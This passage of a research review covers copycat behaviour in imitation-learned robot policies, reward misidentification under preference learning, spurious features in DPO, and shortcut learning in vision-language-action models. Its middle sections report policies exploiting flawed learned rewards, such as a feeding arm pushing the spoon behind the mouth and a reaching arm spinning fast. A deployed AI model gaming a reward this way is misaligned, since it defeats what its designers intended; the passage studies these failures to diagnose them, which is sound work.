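| Hopper | 0.0086 | 0.0011 | 8.0 | 16% |
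| Humanoid | 0.69 | 0.018 | 38.5 | 11% |

The more an imitator's predictability exceeded the expert's, the less reward it earned. The failures also looked like copying. A Walker2d robot fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some HalfCheetah robots never started moving.

Two other factors could explain part of this pattern. Humanoid is a much harder task than HalfCheetah, so its imitator might have done badly for unrelated reasons. And an imitator trained on squared error learns the expert's average action in each situation, which smooths out random variation and makes its behaviour more predictable even if it isn't copying the previous action. Comparisons within each task give better evidence. When Wen and colleagues trained imitators to discard surplus information about the previous action, predictability fell and reward rose in all six tasks.

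The experiment also showed that copying can occur without the symptom that de Haan and colleagues had used to diagnose causal confusion, which was worse performance when the imitator was given history. History improved the reward in five of the six tasks. In HalfCheetah, the reward rose from −38 with one observation to 820 with two, compared with 1,336 for the expert. An imitator can evidently gain from the useful part of its history while losing reward by copying, so an improvement does not rule out the problem.

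### Do newer policies still copy?

The imitators of 2020 were regression policies, which output one action for each input. Many robots now use diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and refine them step by step into a short sequence of actions, called a chunk. Two runs from the same camera image can give different chunks. This is useful when people demonstrated the same job in different ways, because a regression policy would average those ways.

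Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, repeated the measurement on both kinds of policy in three simulated tasks with a robot arm. Their small network predicts each action from only the one before it. They define the action predictability ratio as

$$\frac{\epsilon_{\text{expert}}}{\epsilon_{\text{policy}}}$$

where each $\epsilon$ is the small network's mean squared error. A ratio of 1 means that the policy's actions depend on each other as strongly as the expert's do. A ratio above 1 indicates copying, and one below 1 indicates that the policy's actions hang together less well than the expert's.

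The regression policies had ratios above 1, as in 2020. The diffusion policies had ratios roughly one-tenth to one-hundredth of the expert's, even though they received a long history. Torne and colleagues conclude that these policies make too little use of the past.

Their remedy, past-token prediction, therefore pushes in the opposite direction to the one of 2020. It trains the policy to output the actions it has already taken as well as the ones to come:

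$$\hat{a}_{t-k:t+h} = \pi_\theta(o_{t-k:t})$$

Here $o_{t-k:t}$ are the observations from the past $k$ steps through the current one, and $\hat{a}_{t-k:t+h}$ are the actions over those steps and the next $h$. To reproduce past actions, the network has to preserve information about them that it might otherwise lose.

Processing long series of images takes a lot of computation, so Torne and colleagues split training into stages. They first trained the encoder, the part of the network that processes images, on short histories. Then they froze it, stored its output for every frame and trained the rest of the policy on long histories of these outputs. This matched the performance of ordinary training in about a fifth of the time.

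The method also checks candidate actions while the robot is running. The policy generates several action sequences, each with a reconstruction of the robot's past actions, and the robot carries out the sequence whose reconstruction best matches what it did. Generating five candidates instead of one added about 5% to the success rate in three difficult simulated tasks.

Torne and colleagues trained policies to predict none, half, or all of a 16-step history. As the policies predicted more of the past, the ratio approached the expert's and success rates rose. They then tested policies on four real-robot tasks that require memory, such as moving exactly two scoops into a bowl or replacing one roll of tape with another. Policies without history succeeded 15% of the time on average. Policies with history but no past-token prediction had success rates close to zero in three of the four tasks, while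 those with both averaged 70%.

Of the two weaker kinds of policy, the ones without history miscounted scoops or replaced the wrong object, as one would expect. The ones with plain history instead fumbled their grasps and put things down in the wrong place, although grasping needs little memory.

A low ratio is harder to interpret than a high one. A diffusion policy samples its actions at random, which alone makes them less predictable. A robot that has strayed into an unfamiliar situation may also move erratically, and the low ratio would then be a result of the failure, not its cause. Past-token prediction raised both the ratio and the success rate, which fits Torne and colleagues' explanation but does not rule out the other two.

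### Long histories with more data

Many developers of robot policies, including general-purpose ones, have responded to such results by leaving history out altogether. In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) question whether that is necessary. They trained almost 200 policies with different history lengths, numbers of demonstrations and network designs, and report that plain long histories often work. Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) also raise this possibility in *BPP* for policies that act in chunks.

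The amount of data made a large difference in a task called "square", where the robot places a square nut on a peg. Longer histories reduced success when there were 50 demonstrations, but with 200 the reduction was no longer statistically significant. When the task was lifting a block, longer histories did not reduce success at any amount of data tested. Agarwal and colleagues think this is because lifting tolerates small errors, since a gripper a centimetre off still holds the block.

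Network design also affected performance. A design that keeps past frames separate did better with long histories and little data than one that merges them into a single list of numbers. Agarwal and colleagues found that the diffusion transformer used by Torne and colleagues mostly failed, even when enlarged, and they suggest that this design partly explains earlier reports of collapse with long histories.

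One of their own tasks distinguishes failures of memory from failures of skill. A robot has to push a block from one of two starting places to the centre, move away, and then push the block back to where it came from. With 24 demonstrations, policies with long histories did badly, but when they pushed the block back to one of the two places, it was usually the right one. They had learned to use the history but not to push. With 48 demonstrations, they could do both.

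Even so, Agarwal and colleagues saw the symptom from 2019 again in "square" policies trained on 50 demonstrations with the design that merges all frames. They saved the policies at various stages of training and found that as the history grew longer, both the loss on held-out demonstrations and the success rate fell. They did only one training run for each history length and warn that the result may be noisy.

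They attribute it to overfitting and to the distribution shift that occurs once the policy acts. Copying would produce the same pattern, but they did not measure it, and they note that causal confusion in diffusion policies still needs rigorous study. Too little data, copying and poor network design all lead to a robot that predicts well but acts badly, so success rates alone cannot identify the cause.

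Agarwal and colleagues also cast doubt on the explanation for why past-token prediction works. Their plain long-history policies all predicted past actions, as the standard diffusion policy code does by default, yet some still failed. Freezing the encoder after training it on short histories usually improved success, though not in the block-pushing task. Torne and colleagues had treated freezing as a way to save memory and time, but it may also improve the policy, perhaps because an encoder trained on short histories has less opportunity to pick up patterns that hold only in the demonstrations. The two groups used different network designs, so the disagreement is not settled.

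For small datasets, they propose varying the length of the history during training. In the tests with the fewest demonstrations, long-history policies trained this way matched the best short-history ones. Each success rate comes from the best of several saved versions from a single training run, so small differences between methods mean little.

Copying also occurs in newer policies. *Aero-VPA* (2026) describes a drone controller based on flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, that copies the last velocity command it sent. When the developers withheld that command, the controller relied on the drone's measured velocity instead, which contains much the same information. A drone also needs to know its velocity to fly, so removing every trace of the last action would remove useful information too.

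### The same past with a different destination

If a planner mostly extends the car's past motion, it should do badly when the past stays the same and the destination changes. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, built a driving benchmark on this idea. They kept the first second of 3,888 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company, and searched along the lanes for other places the car could have reached by turning, changing lanes or driving straight. These alternatives brought the total to 9,096 scenes.

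The tested planner had learned by imitation to predict six possible paths from a map and that second of motion. Its plans were run in a simulator where other cars reacted to it, and a drive counted as complete if the car came within two metres of the destination.

| | Completed | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original destinations, most probable path | 51.0% | 12.2% | 4.1% |
| Expanded set, most probable path | 20.6% | 13.8% | 4.3% |
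| Expanded set, path nearest the destination | 30.8% | 15.6% | 8.9% |
| Expanded set, with reinforcement learning | 49.6% | 22.3% | 26.8% |

The set-up explains almost all of the fall from 51.0% to 20.6%. The planner receives no destination, so it picks the same path wherever the car is supposed to go. The expanded set appears to include the original scenes. If the planner completed 51% of those and none of the new ones, its overall rate would be about 22%. Zhou and colleagues call this comparison unfair, so they added the version that chooses whichever of the six paths ends nearest the destination.

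The 30.8% figure is more informative, since it suggests that the six paths often include no usable route to a destination the recorded driver did not choose. The planner may be continuing the car's past motion, certain turns may be rare in the training data, or some of the new destinations may be impossible for any car to reach comfortably at the speed it was going. The benchmark does not separate these possibilities.

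Reinforcement learning raised completion to 49.6%, but the car collided more often and left the road three times as often. The planner with reinforcement learning received the destination as an input, which the imitator lacked, so some of the gain may come from that input.

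## How can a reward model predict preferences well and still reward the wrong behaviour?

A reward model's typical failure is reward misidentification, where it predicts preferences well but a policy trained on its scores behaves badly. The reward model itself does not act, so it cannot get stuck repeating its last action. Tien and colleagues studied reward misidentification in simulated robots whose true reward they knew.

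### Three robots with a known true reward

In Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm has to bring its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. Each simulation comes with a formula for the true reward, which Tien and colleagues used to train an expert policy. They then replaced none, some or all of the expert's actions with random ones to get trajectories of varied quality. They formed all 52,326 possible pairs from 324 trajectories and, in each pair, labelled the trajectory with the higher true reward as preferred.

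A neural network learned a reward from these pairs under the Bradley-Terry model. A new policy then learned by trial and error to maximise this reward, without access to the true one.

| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success of policy trained on learned reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Success of policy trained on true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |
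| Learned reward earned by the first policy | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned reward earned by the second policy | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

The bottom two rows show that the fault is in the learned reward. If reinforcement learning had simply failed to find good behaviour, the successful policy would have earned more of the learned reward than the unsuccessful one, but it earned less.

The new pairs came from 60 further trajectories with the same mixture of expert and random actions. Many of these pairs compared competent movement with nearly random movement, and even a rough reward can rank those correctly. Policy optimisation requires comparisons between much more similar behaviours, including some unlike anything in the dataset.

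More comparisons helped in Feeding, where success rose from 6% with 780 pairs to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with 52,326. Success in Itch Scratching never exceeded about 1%. In Reacher, going from the smallest dataset to the largest raised the reward model's accuracy on new pairs from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the policy's true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7. The largest dataset is less varied than a reader might expect from its size, because each trajectory appears in 323 pairs.

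The failure does not occur in every task. In HalfCheetah, where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the learned reward roughly agreed with the true one on the two larger datasets. Forward speed was one of the reward model's inputs, so the model had very little to learn.

### How a small error becomes the goal

The feeding robot learned to value the signed difference between the spoon and the mouth instead of the distance. Let $d$ be the spoon's position along a line from the front of the face to the back of the head, with the mouth at zero. Leaving out the other parts of the reward, the two versions compare as follows:

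| Spoon's position | True reward, $-\lvert d\rvert$ | Learned reward, $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front of the mouth | −30 | −30 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 30 cm behind the mouth | −30 | 30 |

The two formulas agree everywhere in front of the mouth, and most training trajectories approach from there, so comparing those trajectories cannot show which formula is right. The policy moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it because the learned reward kept rising.

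The spoon's position relative to the mouth affects the true reward, so this model misused a causal input. The spurious feature is the signed difference, which tracks closeness only while the spoon is in front of the mouth.

In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun very fast. The reward model correctly scored folded arms in the dataset below successful reaches. But high speed and high true reward were slightly correlated in the training data, and the model had given speed a small positive weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each unit of speed adds 0.05 to the reward and that speeds in the dataset range from 0 to 2. Speed then adds at most 0.1, which rarely changes the winner of a comparison. An arm spinning at a speed of 100 gains 5, which may be more than it could gain by reaching the target. The test pairs are unlikely to expose this error because they don't include speeds high enough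 for it to matter.

The scratching robot turned the last part of its arm in a circle near the itch. Its reward model had put too much weight on the commands to two joints and had learned a signed difference instead of a distance.

### What made the failure more likely

Tien and colleagues call inputs that do not affect the true reward "distractor features", such as the angles and speeds of Reacher's joints. Removing all of them greatly improved the Reacher policy, and the policy did worse as more of them remained. The reward model's accuracy on new pairs also rose slightly, so the dataset contained some evidence against the distractors. Removing distractors did not help in Feeding, because the main error there involved a causal input.

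The original labels always identified the better trajectory. To imitate human error, Tien and colleagues also simulated four imperfect raters. The first chose at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry model, and mislabelled less than 3% of pairs. The second gave more weight to the end of a trajectory, the third skipped pairs in which both trajectories were poor, and the fourth picked the wrong trajectory 10% of the time. The policies did much worse with these labels, even though the reward models' accuracy on new pairs stayed high. For the Bradley-Terry rater and the rater that skipped pairs, accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels.

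Larger networks did not reliably help either. Only in Feeding, with the largest dataset, did the policy improve steadily as the reward model grew.

To see why accuracy was such a poor guide, Tien and colleagues used a measure called EPIC to calculate how far each learned reward was from the true one. A distance of 0 means the two rewards are equivalent for choosing a policy. The distance depends on the situations used to compare them, so the team calculated it both for situations in the training data and for those the policy reached.

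| Learned reward | Distance in training situations | Distance in situations the policy reached |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Perfect labels, Feeding | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Bradley-Terry rater, Feeding | 0.136 | 0.164 |

The larger network was closer to the true reward on the training data but further from it on the states the policy visited. Noisy labels had the same effect, though the differences are small and come from only three training runs. An engineer could not use this measure to choose a reward model, because computing it requires the true reward.

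The largest effect came from hiding causes. In a further Feeding experiment, the policy succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model received every feature that affects the true reward. When the model could not observe the food, success fell to 4%. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. (The 97% is far above the 60% of the main experiment, so the set-ups evidently differ, and only the comparison within this experiment is informative.)

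A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, but the reward model needed information about the food to learn what counts as feeding someone. Without it, the reward model put too much weight on the causes it could observe and on irrelevant features, such as a joint angle. Engineers who choose a robot's sensors based on what the robot needs to act could easily leave out something the reward model needs.

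A reward model can fail even when it observes every cause of the true reward. In an itch-scratching task studied by Tien and colleagues, a scratch counts only if the tool touches the skin near the itch, has moved far enough since the last contact, and does not press too hard. The reward model had perfect labels, no distractors, and all the measurements needed to work this out, but the policy trained on it still could not scratch. Performance rose sharply when they added an input that directly indicated whether a scratch had taken place. They suspect that, without this input, the model relied on simple correlates that hold throughout a trajectory instead of learning a rule that combines several measurements.

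### Keeping the policy near the training data

A reward model may be accurate only near its training data, so Tien and colleagues tried penalising the policy for leaving those data. They trained a second network to distinguish situations in the training data from those a policy had reached. They used its output to estimate the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions and subtracted a multiple of this estimate from the learned reward. None of the four penalty strengths they tried helped, and performance got even worse. They think the policy exploited errors in the penalty as well as in the reward.

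This result does not directly carry over to the penalty in RLHF, where the program can calculate the divergence between the policy and the reference policy from the probabilities they assign to each response. The robots' penalty came from another learned model, which stayed fixed while the policy moved into situations absent from that model's training data.

Another possible remedy is to collect new comparisons during training. In each round of a preliminary test, Tien and colleagues took 10 trajectories from the latest policy, labelled every pair that included at least one of them, and continued training both the reward model and the policy. After 50 rounds, the reward model's test error was very low, but the policy still performed poorly.

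### Reward confusion in a grid world

The robot simulations contain many correlations that nobody planned. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) instead built six small tasks with spurious features they chose themselves. In offline preference learning, the reward model learns from trajectories collected before any policy is trained on its scores.

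In three of the tasks, an agent walks across a grid to a goal while carrying a glass of water. The water ripples when the agent moves and becomes calm when it stands still. If the recorded agents walk straight to the goal and stop, calm water indicates success. A reward model can therefore learn to reward calm water, and a policy can earn that reward by standing still anywhere. One version adds obstacles that sometimes block the agent far from the goal, so the dataset includes some examples of calm water without success.

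The other three tasks change between training and testing. For example, the correct door is usually in the upper wall during training but can be in any wall during testing. In each of these tasks, the spurious rule holds in 90% of training cases.

Standard preference learning gave erratic results. In a version of the water task with a strip of lava to avoid, the average return over five runs was 8.7, with a standard deviation of 12.8. According to Chen and colleagues, the main difference between methods was how often the reward model learned the spurious goal. When a dataset barely distinguishes two goals, which one the model learns can depend on chance in training.

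Their remedy changes which comparisons the rater makes. The method keeps a ranked list of trajectories and asks the rater where each new one belongs, with ties allowed. If the list has 16 places, finding the right one takes about four or five well-chosen comparisons. The new trajectory's position then gives a preference label for its comparison with every other trajectory on the list. To choose the next trajectory, the method estimates which one would most reduce uncertainty about the reward model's weights. In effect, it looks for trajectories that would rank differently under the different goals still compatible with the data.

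In the lava task, this raised the average return to 17.7 and cut the standard deviation to 2.0. The method had the highest average in five of the six tasks, but Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong. No method did well at finding the right door. The raters in these tests made few errors. The method could be sensitive to rater errors, since one wrong answer can put a trajectory in the wrong place and produce many wrong labels.

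### Two routes to a spurious weight

In their paper on spurious correlations in preference optimisation, Moya and colleagues calculate how much weight DPO would give a spurious feature if it had unlimited training data. They assume that the implicit reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, so a preference pair affects training only through the differences between the features of the preferred and rejected responses.

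Take one causal feature, quality, and one spurious feature, length. Let $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ be the average amounts by which winners exceed losers in quality and in length. Let $\Sigma_{cc}$ and $\Sigma_{ss}$ be the averages of the squared differences in quality and in length, and $\Sigma_{cs}$ the average product of the two differences. Because the logistic function is curved, there is generally no exact formula for the best weights. Moya and colleagues therefore assume that differences in implicit reward stay small and replace the curve with a straight line. The error this makes in a predicted probability is below 0.02 for reward differences up to 1, and below 0.12 for differences up to 2. For two features, the weight on length becomes

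$$w_s = \frac{2\,(\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s - \Sigma_{cs}\,\mu_c)}{\Sigma_{cc}\,\Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{cs}^2}$$

The term with $\mu_s$ is the mean difference. As in the four-point dataset, every example has equal influence at the start, so if winners are longer on average, the first step raises the weight on length. The term with $\Sigma_{cs}$, which the paper calls leakage, can give length a weight even if winners and losers are equally long on average, as long as differences in length correlate with differences in quality.

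The word "leakage" suggests that length takes over some of the weight that belongs to quality. In this simple case, it does something else. Suppose $\Sigma_{cc}$ and $\Sigma_{ss}$ are 1, $\Sigma_{cs}$ is 0.8 and winners exceed losers in quality by 0.10 on average:

| Average difference in length, $\mu_s$ | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | −0.44 |
| 0.08 | 0.20 | 0 |
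| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

In the top row, longer answers tend to be better, yet winners and losers are equally long on average. That can happen only if the shorter of two equally good answers tends to win, so the model learns to penalise length. Balancing average length therefore does not ensure that a model will ignore it. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its method for teaching language models new facts from preference pairs. The method adds pairs that cancel the average difference in style at the start of training, but style still affects what the model learns if it is correlated with factual accuracy.

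In the middle row, the mean difference and leakage cancel exactly. Moya and colleagues prove that the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero whenever there is a mean difference or a correlation, meaning that it is nonzero except when such a cancellation occurs. Exact cancellation would have probability zero if the averages were drawn at random. The theorem also requires $\Sigma_{cc}\Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{cs}^2$ to be positive, so it doesn't apply when quality and length always move together in fixed proportion.

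More data of the same kind do not change these averages, so they do not remove the weight. Whether it does harm depends on deployment. To a first approximation, if quality differences stay the same on average, the fit to the true preferences changes by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w_s\,\big(\mu_s^{\text{deployment}} - \mu_s^{\text{training}}\big)$$

If $w_s$ is positive and better answers stop being longer, the fit gets worse. If the average difference in length stays the same, the approximation predicts that the fit will not get worse.

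Moya and colleagues also tested DPO on models that do not satisfy their assumptions. They fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to choose the better of two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while details such as lobby size were only correlated with the right choice. Accuracy was 92% on new pairs with the same correlation, 74% with the correlation removed and 64% with it reversed. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post by the same researchers, gives the training correlation as 0.99, so the model had very few training pairs from which it could learn which details to ignore.

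The post also reports that, with the correlation reversed, a neural network's accuracy stayed around 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. This is better evidence that more data may not help, but it still covers only one artificial task.

### Why a correct Bradley-Terry model is an exception

These results seem to contradict a standard result about maximum likelihood, the principle behind the preference loss. If raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model observes every cause of their choices, the weight on a redundant feature goes to zero as the amount of data grows without limit.

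For any pair, the expected loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one. A model that uses only quality, with the right weight, predicts the true probability for every pair, so no model can have a lower expected loss. If quality and length vary separately, no other set of weights makes the same predictions, so the loss has a unique minimum, where the weight on length is zero.

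The two results fit together once one works out which averages a Bradley-Terry rater produces. Suppose the rater's reward is $w$ times quality, and preferences are weak enough for the straight-line approximation. Then

$$\mu_c = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Sigma_{cc}\,w, \qquad \mu_s = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Sigma_{cs}\,w$$

Winners are longer on average only because they are better. Substituting these values into the formula for $w_s$ makes the numerator zero. With $w = 0.2$, the same values give the averages in the middle row of the table.

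A correct Bradley-Terry model therefore produces the exact cancellation that the theorem excludes. Moya and colleagues' theory does not assume that raters follow this model, and uses only the averages of feature differences. The practical disagreement is whether real preference data ever satisfy the conditions for cancellation.

A reward model may learn to reward length for several reasons. Raters may like length for its own sake. The model may measure quality only roughly, or miss a cause of their preferences that tends to accompany length. The true reward may also be too complicated for the model, as with the scratching robot.

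The post on tie training claims that, under its assumptions, a spurious feature gains weight even when labels perfectly match the true quality of the responses. For example, suppose the better response always wins and is never the shorter one. Every training pair then either raises the weight on length or leaves it unchanged. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a longer and better response sometimes loses, and these losses lower the weight. They also carry information about the size of the difference in quality, since they are more frequent when the difference is small.

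Tien and colleagues' results show that the guarantee for unlimited, varied data offers little assurance in practice. One of their simulated raters followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and its labels led to worse policies than perfect labels did. The reward model was trained on only 324 trajectories, most of which approached the goal in similar ways.

### What preference data must contain

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar approach the problem from the side of data collection. Let $L(x;y,y')$ be the choice that a rater would make if given prompt $x$ and responses $y$ and $y'$. Under their conditions of consistency, no confounding and overlap,

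$$\mathbb{E}[L(x;y,y')] = \mathbb{E}[L \mid X=x,\,Y=y,\,Y'=y']$$

The left side is what would happen if someone assigned these texts to raters, and the right side is what was recorded for the raters who happened to see them. Because the Bradley-Terry model links choice probabilities to reward differences, we can then calculate those differences from the records.

Consistency, the condition that the label belongs to exactly those texts, would fail if the screen had cut off the end of one response.

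Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example of confounding, the medical experts who like jargon, concerns a system in which users write their own prompts and then rate the responses. Suppose experts choose the answer with jargon 80% of the time and other users 30% of the time, whatever the question. If experts write 90% of specialised prompts and 10% of general ones, the records look like this:

| | Specialised prompts | General prompts |
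|---|---|---|
| Share choosing jargon, users rate their own prompts | 75% | 35% |
| Share choosing jargon, prompts assigned at random to equal numbers of each group | 55% | 55% |

A reward model trained on the top row learns to favour jargon in answers to specialised questions, although the difference between 75% and 35% comes entirely from who asked. A patient with a rare disease then gets an answer written for doctors.

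Random assignment removes this bias, but the raters still disagree. The 55% in the bottom row describes neither experts nor other users, and a policy trained on it would suit one group at the expense of the other. Predicting what a particular user wants also requires information about that user.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested confounding with HH-RLHF, a dataset in which raters judged some conversations for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The two sets have different kinds of prompts, so a model can rely on the type of prompt instead of the rater's aim. Other researchers had already generated labels for the missing combinations, such as the helpfulness of answers to prompts from the harmlessness set. The reward models received the rater's aim as an input, and the experiment varied how often that aim matched the type of prompt.

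When the rater's aim and the prompt type always matched in training, all three model designs were just under 55% accurate on mismatched pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose as the training data included more mismatched pairs. A design with separate outputs for the two aims did better than one that received the aim as another input, and penalising traces of the aim in the model's internal representation of the text helped further. But no design could make up for the combinations of aim and prompt type missing from the training data. Outside an experiment, engineers usually do not know each rater's aim, which makes the problem harder.

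Literal overlap is impossible for text, because every prompt and every pair of responses would need some chance of appearing. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore require overlap only for a limited set of underlying features, such as correctness and tone, and also require that these features capture everything that affects the reward. A model can then judge a new text using what it learned from other texts with the same features.

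The robot experiments show what happens when some of these conditions fail. Their labels were perfect and therefore consistent, and there was no confounding because no rater influenced which trajectories appeared. But overlap was lacking in the feeding robot's data, which contained few spoon positions behind the mouth. When the reward model's inputs left out the food, its features no longer captured everything that affected the reward.

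Overlap can also exist but be too limited. To measure the effect, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses scored for truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined the reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and trained reward models on subsets that differed in the correlation between the two scores. They then tested each model on new pairs with the same correlation as its training data and on pairs with a negative correlation.

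| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on familiar pairs hardly changed, but accuracy on the others fell by almost seven points. Both features cause the reward here, so the models went wrong without any irrelevant feature, because the data made it hard to tell how much each cause mattered. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that no combination of scores was strictly missing, so unlimited data would in principle solve the problem. In the full UltraFeedback dataset, the correlation between the two scores is 0.63.

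## Which spurious features do large robot and language models rely on today?

Nobody can list every correlation in the data behind a large model, so researchers pick a feature they suspect, change it while keeping the rest of the input the same, and check whether the output changes. A change shows that the model relies on the feature, but not that the feature is spurious, because people may want the model to respond to it. In robotics, it is usually clear which features are spurious. For example, a robot should not choose its task based on the camera angle. This is harder to tell with text, because raters often want a feature in some answers and not in others.

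### Robots that read the task from the scene

Many general-purpose robot policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Developers start with a vision-language model already trained on images and text, then train it further on robot demonstrations. These demonstrations often come from Open X-Embodiment, which combines over a million recordings from many separately collected datasets.

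In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) instructed three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel. In the simulator, all three consistently went to pick up a Coke can instead. The spoon and can tasks come from different sub-datasets, so both were in the training data, but the instruction did not determine which one the policies carried out.

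To find out why, they compared the opening images of the recordings in 27 sub-datasets. Images within a sub-dataset are far more alike than those in standard photograph collections, and images from different sub-datasets form separate clusters. Of 182,158 tasks, only 165 appear in more than one sub-dataset, and most sub-datasets have fewer than ten. The policy can therefore identify the sub-dataset from a view of the room, which narrows down the task before it uses the instruction.

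Xing and colleagues calculate how strong this link is for two sub-datasets of equal size that share no tasks and no viewpoints. Within each one, task and viewpoint vary independently. The normalised mutual information, which is 0 if task and viewpoint are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other, is then

$$\frac{4}{4 + S}$$

where $S$ is the sum of four entropies, which measure variety in bits: one for the tasks and one for the viewpoints of each sub-dataset. With one task and one viewpoint per sub-dataset, all four are 0 and the result is 1. With four equally common tasks and four viewpoints in each, every entropy is 2 bits, so $S$ is 8 and the result is 0.33. With sixteen of each, it is still 0.2. Variety within a sub-dataset weakens the link but cannot remove it, because the viewpoint still identifies the sub-dataset.

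Removing the link requires sub-datasets to overlap. A second theorem in the same work gives an upper limit on the link that falls to zero when both sub-datasets contain all the same tasks and viewpoints. As stated, this is too optimistic, because the shared tasks and viewpoints must also be equally common in both. Suppose one laboratory records task A 90% of the time and uses the left camera 90% of the time, while another does each 10% of the time. Every combination occurs in both laboratories, yet 82% of all left-camera recordings show task A.

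Xing and colleagues then trained three policies in a simulation where a robot arm puts a bowl on a plate. In half of the training data, one range of camera angles appeared with one set of bowl positions, and in the other half, different angles appeared with different positions. They tested the policies with the pairings swapped. Widening the range of angles within each half, or moving the two ranges closer together, made all three policies rely less on shortcuts. Adding bowl positions helped the two policies that receive instructions but not the one that works from images alone.

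Adding camera angles hurt one policy, MiniVLA, when each task had its own angle. Its success on new combinations of task and angle fell to zero when the number of angles rose from 2 to 10, because the extra angles had split the data into ten isolated pieces.

They also tested π0, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, on a real robot arm. They fine-tuned it on two tasks, each filmed by a different camera, and then swapped the cameras. Reviewers scored a video of each trial from 0, if the robot attempted the instructed task, to 1, if it attempted the task paired with that camera in fine-tuning.

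| Training data | Average shortcut score | Success with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, one camera each | 0.6 | 20% |
| Plus a third object filmed by both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| Plus artificial images from the other camera's viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |

Adding the third object is the more interesting remedy, because the two original tasks still had only one camera each. Training on one task filmed from both sides was apparently enough to teach the policy to ignore the viewpoint. The percentages are rough, because each condition had only about ten trials. The study shows that Open X-Embodiment encourages shortcuts and that small experiments with the same structure produce them, but it does not identify which correlations policies use when trained on the whole collection.

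### When the cue contradicts the instruction

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, found large differences in how models trained on the same demonstrations fail, so the structure of the data is not the whole explanation. They trained several VLAs on pairs of tasks, each with its own visual cue, then swapped the cues at test time. In one simulation, the cue was the camera angle. In another, the robot had to put a cube on the left or right mat, and the cue was a brown or white background. The shortcut rate is the share of swapped trials in which the robot attempted the task that had been paired with the cue in training.

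| Policy | Camera angle: success | Camera angle: shortcut rate | Background: success | Background: shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| SmolVLA without earlier robot training | 4% | 17% | 0% | 100% |
| SmolVLA with an older vision-language model | 4% | 45% | 0% | 100% |
| π0 | 0% | 99% | 0% | 100% |
| π0.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

When the cues matched those in training, the same policies succeeded in 34% to 70% of trials in the first simulation and 90% to 98% in the second. π0.5 succeeded in 97% of trials in the second simulation, so it would have looked nearly perfect in an ordinary test.

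The first two rows differ only in whether the part of the network that produces movements was pretrained on other robot data. With this pretraining, SmolVLA never attempted the wrong task. The choice of vision-language model also mattered. A version of SmolVLA built on Qwen2.5-VL had a low success rate and took many shortcuts, even though Qwen2.5-VL was the strongest of the tested models on general benchmarks.

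SmolVLA clearly depends on the background, since its success fell from 98% to 5% when the background changed, yet its shortcut rate was 0%. In that simulation, the shortcut rate depends only on which of the robot's two grippers closes nearest the cube, so it does not count cases where the background disrupts the rest of the movement.

A real two-armed robot had to put a cup on the left or right target. When only the cup's colour correlated with the task, SmolVLA succeeded in 77.5% of swapped trials and took no shortcuts. When a blue towel in the background served as a second cue, success fell to 47.5% and the shortcut rate rose to 27.5%. With the towel added, the shortcut rate of the version with the older vision-language model rose from 17.5% to 100%.

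Gerigk and colleagues also blocked the flow of information from the image or the instruction at one layer at a time. In the early layers, the image pushed the planned action towards the cue's task. In SmolVLA, the instruction pulled it back in later layers. In the policies prone to shortcuts, this correction was weak or in the wrong direction.

Their remedy, task scrubbing, adds a small classifier trained to identify the task from the image features alone, and trains the visual part of the network to make that classifier fail. In the camera-angle test, this cut π0's shortcut rate from 99% to 0% and raised its success rate to 48%. For π0.5, one of three training runs still had a shortcut rate of about 90%. Even where scrubbing worked, a new classifier could still identify the task from the image features. A network can therefore represent a cue without acting on it, so finding the cue inside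 a network does not prove that the network relies on it.

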